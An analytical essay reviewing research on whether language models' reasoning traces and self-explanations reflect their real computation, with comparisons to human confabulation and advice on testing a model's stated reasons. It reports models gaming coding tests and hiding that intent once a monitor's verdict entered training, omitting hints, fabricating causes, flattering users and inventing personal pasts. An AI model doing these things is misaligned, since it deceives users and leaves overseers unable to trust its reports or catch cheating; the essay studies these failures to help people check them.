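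In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's reasoning traces as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor caught many attempts to pass the tests without solving the problem. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. With too much of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intention in the trace, so a trace with no sign of cheating became weaker evidence that the model hadn't cheated.

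A trace trained in this way may still carry out part of the computation, because the model can keep the necessary steps while omitting its aim or describing it in harmless terms. The edits that Lanham's team used can therefore show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text discloses the model's real aim.

Users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary of the trace. The summary played no part in producing the answer, and it isn't a self-explanation if a separate model wrote it. It can omit the only sentence in which the model mentioned a hint, or turn a hesitant, contradictory trace into a tidy argument. Users can't check for either problem without the original, and they can't edit a hidden trace to see whether the answer changes. A summary can help them follow a solution, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is very weak evidence that there was none.

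### When each kind deserves more weight

A trace deserves the most weight when the model fails at the task without it, changing a step changes the answer in the expected way, the reader has the original text, and the developer has not trained the model on how its traces read. Outsiders usually can't verify the last condition, so they depend on developers to disclose it. Even then, readers should trust a trace more for what it contains than for what it omits. A sentence such as "the user wants me to pick A, so I will" in a trace is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a sentence proves little. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker making the same point about people who think aloud.

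An explanation given afterwards deserves more weight when its claims are easy to check without trusting the model. A user can look up whether a profile lacks a date, or change the detail described as decisive and ask again in a new conversation. Such an explanation is also often the better choice for someone who wants to predict how the model will treat similar cases but has no time to read 700 words of reasoning.

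Ericsson and Simon's advice on how to ask applies only partly to models. Asking quickly matters less, because a model doesn't forget the conversation within seconds as a person might, though some programs delete the trace before the next question. Asking open questions probably matters more. A model can answer yes or no to "Did the professor's opinion influence you?" without any information about the cause. It is better to ask first what the model considered and save the direct question for last, so that it can't suggest the earlier answers.

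## What the human findings imply for trusting AI self-explanations

However a user words the question, she still has to decide how much to believe the reply. The research on people seems to offer a shortcut. If models explain themselves much as people do, she could trust a model's reasons about as far as psychologists would trust a person's. The argument from analogy goes like this:

1. People explain their own behavior mainly by applying causal theories they share with other people, not by observing what caused it.
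2. Language models learned to explain behavior from text that people wrote, so they learned the same theories.
3. People and models both leave out causes that these theories don't lead anyone to expect.
4. Two explainers that use the same theories and leave out the same causes deserve the same discount.
5. So a model's self-explanations deserve the discount that a person's do.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all four need qualification.

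### Testing the premises

The first premise is stronger than the evidence supports. People choosing between homes reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each feature. They did so better than outsiders who had seen all their choices, so they were relying on more than a shared theory.

People also explain themselves differently from how they explain others, in a way that a shared theory doesn't predict. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, the philosopher Sophie Keeling describes a 2007 study by Malle, Knobe and Nelson. Participants recalled a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what both sides had done. Other participants then explained the same behavior based on those accounts. The people involved more often cited considerations that had counted in favor of an action, while the outsiders more often cited causes such as character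 traits.

In a 2002 study by Pronin, Lin and Ross, participants were told they had scored above or below average on a supposed test of social intelligence. Those with high scores thought better of the test. After learning about the tendency to protect one's self-image, participants were more willing to see it in another person's opinion of the test than in their own. Their access to their own thoughts doesn't seem to explain this. In a later experiment, some participants could read what the other person had been thinking, and it made hardly any difference.

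Keeling proposes that people confabulate because they feel obliged to have reasons for their attitudes and to know what those reasons are. Someone who prefers a branded yogurt because the advertising made it look sophisticated would seem at fault if she gave that reason, so she talks about the flavor. Her wish to have met the obligation biases how she weighs the evidence about herself. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people invent such reasons more readily for themselves than for others. But if this account is right, this motive causes some of the error in human explanations, and nobody has shown that models have it.

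The second premise is true of a model's early training, but it may be a reason to trust models less than people, because the theories in human text are about people. Someone who says she carried the 1 will often be right, because she learned that method at school. Claude also said it carried the 1, but its computation seems to have had no such step. Theories borrowed from human text do better on ordinary choices, where another model's explanation was nearly as useful for predicting a model's answers as the model's own explanation.

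Later training also changes what models learned from text. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) attribute the persuasiveness of self-explanations partly to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users.

The third premise understates how models fail. Models also omit causes that almost any theory of behavior would include, such as a professor's recommendation, and they sometimes replace the real cause with a false one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) treats these as separate failures. The researchers inserted a rationale into a model's reasoning for leaving out an answer it would normally give. In one example, the rationale for leaving out Einstein was that people use his name in pseudoscience. A model that later cited this concern disclosed the cause. A model that said Einstein had done most of his work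 before the 20th century fabricated a cause, because the question was about the 20th century and Einstein appeared in about 99 percent of the answers without the rationale. Both failures keep the real cause from the reader, but a fabrication also leads her to check the wrong thing.

The fourth premise would be doubtful even if people and models made identical errors, because the pressures on them and the available remedies differ. People learn which excuses others accept, but training on human preferences directly adjusts a model's weights to produce acceptable explanations. Researchers can also rerun a model, inspect its activations and train it to report better. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. They also cite an attempt to train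 models to write more accurate reasoning traces, which only partly worked. On complex problems, the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't caused their answers.

The analogy with humans gives users a good reason not to assume that a sensible explanation is accurate. Evidence of how much to distrust a model's explanations has to come from experiments on models, and the right amount will differ between, say, an explanation of why the model preferred one condo to another and an explanation of how it added two numbers.

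### Is "confabulation" the right word?

The analogy also suggests that models confabulate in something like the human sense. Many of their explanations are ill-grounded, but the usual definitions of confabulation, including Hirstein's and those Bortolotti compares, also require the speaker to believe what they say.

Philosophers also disagree about why people confabulate. As Keeling reports, Hirstein suggests that they want to avoid saying "I don't know". Bortolotti and Cox point out that other people reward an answer, and Sullivan-Bissett points out that answering avoids embarrassment. A model could show the same behavior without any of these motives. If its training rewarded answering more than admitting ignorance, it would tend to answer, whether or not it had beliefs.

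Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, avoids the question of inner experience by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we can attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. By this standard, GPT-5.2 hardly believed its stated principle of not taking active measures, since it chose to swerve when the men and women in the traffic dilemma changed places. But the standard is strict, because plenty of people sincerely hold principles that they don't act on.

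Other terms, such as rationalization, may fit some cases better than confabulation. Rationalization means building a case for an answer that is already settled, as Claude did when it invented a cosine value by working backwards from the user's answer. The term applies whether or not the speaker believes the answer, since a lawyer can build a case for a client she thinks is guilty.

Role play is another possible explanation. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that when users described something they had lived through and asked a model to respond in kind, the model invented a past for itself in about 40 percent of its turns. In one, it claimed that it used to volunteer on a youth crisis line, "so I get it". It still invented a past in 22 percent of turns with a plain assistant prompt, which the study takes as evidence that it wasn't just playing a requested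 role. That rules out a role assigned by the prompt, but the model could still be playing one learned in training, since sympathetic listeners in human text usually do have a past. An instruction could also remove the behavior, which suggests it is less fixed than a patient's false memory.

| Description | What it requires besides an inaccurate explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model treats the account as true, unaware that it lacks grounds | The model later acts on the account, and repeats it when candor would cost nothing |
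| Rationalization | The model builds reasons for a settled answer | The reasons follow a change in the answer, but changing the reasons leaves the answer alone |
| Role play | The account belongs to a character | The account changes with the character |
| Strategic misreport | The model uses information about the cause in order to hide it | The account changes when misleading the reader becomes more or less useful |

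An explanation can fit more than one description. "Confabulation" is still a convenient word for fluent, poorly grounded self-explanations, as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the model was sincere.

### Telling confabulation from deception

*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* calls the same invented life stories both "self-confabulation" and "deception". The two claims need different evidence, because confabulation implies that the model isn't hiding anything. The inventions appeared about as often in the model's reasoning trace as in its reply, so the trace gave no sign that the model reasoned one way and wrote another, though a trace can leave out some of the reasoning.

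Shkolnikov argues that a model initiates deception itself only if it produces the output partly because the output misleads the reader, and only if the deceptive goal is its own. He criticizes an experiment in which models said whether one entity could contact another under given rules, then answered a simpler question meant to reveal what they really believed. Conflicting answers looked like deception. Shkolnikov objects that the second answer shows what the model favors after a different, easier question, not what it believed when it gave the first.

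If a model's explanation leaves out a hint, researchers would have to find out whether information about the hint affected the explanation before concluding that the model concealed it. A model is hardly concealing information that the computation behind its explanation never uses. Eftekharizadeh looked for such an effect in small models but could not establish one.

The next step would be to keep the hint the same and vary the consequences of disclosing it. Suppose a model sees a leaked exam answer, and its instructions say in half of the runs that graders reject answers based on leaks, and in the other half that graders accept them. If the model left out the leak equally often in both halves, this would look like confabulation or habit. If it left out the leak mainly when graders would reject the answer, this would look like concealment, although the model might have read the warning as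 a request not to mention leaks. A stronger test would keep the text the same and change the model's internal representation of how the graders will react.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Gema and colleagues told models that someone would monitor their reasoning, the models tailored their answers to the user about as openly as they did without the warning. When OpenAI penalized a model for revealing in its reasoning trace that it was cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. The training may have just removed the incriminating sentences, without the model ever representing what the monitor would think, even though the result looks like deception.

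### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is unfair to demand better explanations for automated decisions, such as those on loans and bail, than people give for their own. Officials can give reasons for a decision, it argues, but they can't reveal the mental process behind it, which often involves hunches, and people frequently invent their reasons afterwards. Society accepts these reasons because they are the kind people use to justify actions. Zerilli and colleagues would ask only for the same kind of reasons from machines, because they worry that a stricter rule could shut out the most capable systems. A committee of the UK House of Lords, for example, wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, even if it was less accurate.

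People may demand more of machines because they overestimate how well they understand other people. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues gave this explanation for the public's greater concern about algorithms.

Two philosophers who defend a higher standard for machines answered Zerilli and colleagues with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent wrong readings to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. Described in terms of reasons, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description doesn't help prevent another crash because it omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor. The two philosophers add that people can inspect and change software far more easily than a brain, so people bear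 more responsibility for what software does.

They also point out that some systems may have no reasons for their outputs. An image classifier might detect dogs by combining pixel values in a way that matches no human concept. This problem would be hidden in a chatbot, because a chatbot can produce a reason for any answer.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines are as transparent as people but argues that their hidden processes are more dangerous. The hidden processes in human minds are fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe, while AI systems change quickly and differ from one another. A prejudiced official discriminates in familiar ways, but an algorithm might discriminate in new ways, and its plausible explanation might hide this. Some of Hill's examples are extreme, such as an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but his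 point about familiarity doesn't depend on them. That point also weakens the argument from analogy, because listeners can correct for errors they expect.

Barez and colleagues give three further reasons to ask more of models than of people. In critical fields, others can check what a person says using evidence such as official documents and licenses. People don't normally learn to keep their stated reasoning separate from their thoughts, but training can teach a model to do so. And it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will, but not to inspect a model's activations. The last reason is weaker in practice because, as Barez and colleagues accept, the most precise tools for inspecting models often work poorly on large ones.

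*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) seeks a single standard for human and machine decisions by starting from the person affected. An opaque decision can threaten her autonomy whether a person or a machine makes it. Hiring committees usually give brief reasons, such as a candidate's lack of relevant experience, without describing the brain processes behind the decision. A similarly brief reason from a machine might be enough, but it would have to be true. An applicant who spends a year gaining experience because of an invented reason wastes that year, whether the reason came from a person or a machine.

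Zerilli and colleagues are right that this applicant needs reasons rather than a list of activations, but that doesn't mean a machine's reasons need as little checking as a person's. A company can test a model's stated reason by rerunning the model with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a hiring committee. When the test is so easy and a wrong reason can harm someone, it is fair to expect the company to run it.

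### How much already depends on reasoning traces

Researchers often rely on a model's stated reasoning without such a test. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers, and it identified 217 in which a central claim would fail if the stated reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. Of these, 186 used the reasoning as part of a method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 used it to support claims about safety or deployment. The share was nearly as high in autonomous systems (14 of 37 papers) as in medicine, but lower in law and finance (3 of 13). The overall share did not decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

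The total of 217 may be much too high. When the team classified 100 of the papers by hand, it rejected ten that GPT-4o had counted as relying on traces. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 of the 100, so the check removed nearly half. GPT-4o may also have missed some papers, but Barez and colleagues don't say how many. Nine of the ten rejected papers didn't claim that traces explain the model, though many used traces in their methods, such as for a training signal. Some of these methods might still work better with accurate traces.

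In a separate set of 276 papers whose main goal was to make models interpretable, 20 used reasoning traces as their method and another 81 used them as one part of it.

Ordinary users have even less protection from misleading explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, so a bad explanation can make an error harder to notice than having no explanation.

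### Naming a bias without avoiding it

A model's criticism of its own reasoning can be as misleading as its defense of an answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Lee had chosen answers that went against stereotype. The teenager wrote formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the oldest writer wanted season tickets for hockey. In most sessions, Lee then revealed who had written what and asked the model to explain its choices.

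The table shows each model's accuracy and average confidence when it had no information about where the answers came from. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The last column shows the number of explanations, from a larger set of sessions, that contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping".

| Model | Correct matches | Confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
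| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, the least accurate and the most confident. It assigned the teenager's answer to an adult 90 percent of the time. Lee concludes that the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most governed by it.

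That is a little too strong. A model that makes more mistakes has more of them to explain, and DeepSeek had the right answers by the time it explained itself, which made the stereotype easy to identify. Mistakes alone don't explain why DeepSeek mentioned stereotypes more often, since GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and mentioned them only twice. But DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been correct. It couldn't use that diagnosis to avoid later mistakes because every session started afresh.

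In some sessions, Lee also asked the models beforehand to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 percent, while DeepSeek's remained low, at 18 percent. DeepSeek could describe the problem afterwards but didn't benefit from a warning about it. The study can't show how common the bias is, because it used only three texts and one topic and had no human participants for comparison. But DeepSeek's case shows that a model can criticize itself perceptively and still judge badly.

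Chacón Sartori found a related split in technical work. When models tried to make compiled programs run better, where they could observe little of what determined the result, they acted successfully more often than they explained correctly, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the settings of machine-learning systems, where they could observe more, they explained correctly more often than they acted successfully, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have used coherence to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They were mostly about why a change would work, not why the model had chosen it, so they are better evidence about fluency than about self-knowledge.

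### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Since accuracy is so hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also ask whether an explanation helps people decide and act well. They would treat the explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than an account of how the model reached its answer. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers could then test whether the explanations improve doctors' decisions. The paper is a position statement and reports no such test.

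Herrewijnen and colleagues don't want usefulness to replace accuracy, because they think nobody can safely act on an inaccurate explanation. This view is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments, since an argument can be sound even if it played no part in producing the answer.

How much the model's route to a diagnosis matters depends on the doctor's purpose. If she wants to know whether this patient has pneumonia, she can check the cited symptoms and scans herself, so she has little need to know how the model reached its answer. That knowledge becomes much more important when she is deciding whether to rely on the model for the next hundred patients. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification could help a doctor confirm that diagnosis while hiding a flaw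 that will produce wrong ones later.

### Checking a stated reason

Suppose a manager gives a model two job applications, and it recommends the first applicant because of his experience. She could first ask which facts about each applicant the model considered and where they appear in the files. She can check that list against the files, but she can't check whether experience was decisive. There is also reason to expect people to report the contents of their thinking more accurately than the causes of their decisions. Models can invent contents too, as the voice assistant did with its secret number, but here the manager could catch an invented qualification by checking the files.

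An explanation's detail or confidence is no reason to trust it. When experimenters secretly swapped people's choices, people described the swapped choices as confidently as their real ones. In Lee's study, only one of the six models was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Three were more confident when they were wrong.

If she suspects that the order of the files mattered, she can swap them and run each order several times, each time in a new conversation. If the model recommends the same applicant in nine of ten runs when his file comes first but in only three of ten when it comes second, order made a large difference, even if no explanation mentioned it.

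She can test the stated reason in the same way, by giving both applicants equal experience. She also needs a comparison in which she changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change a model's answer, so without this comparison she might attribute a changed answer to experience when an irrelevant edit would have changed it too.

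This approach treats the stated reason as a hypothesis, and it works best if she decides beforehand what would count against it. If experience was decisive, the model's preference should weaken once both applicants have the same amount. If it doesn't weaken, the stated reason is probably wrong, or the preferred applicant had another strength that was enough on its own. If it does weaken, she can expect experience to matter in similar applications, though she still won't know how the model compared the two applicants. If she can't rerun the model, she should set its reason aside and decide from the files.
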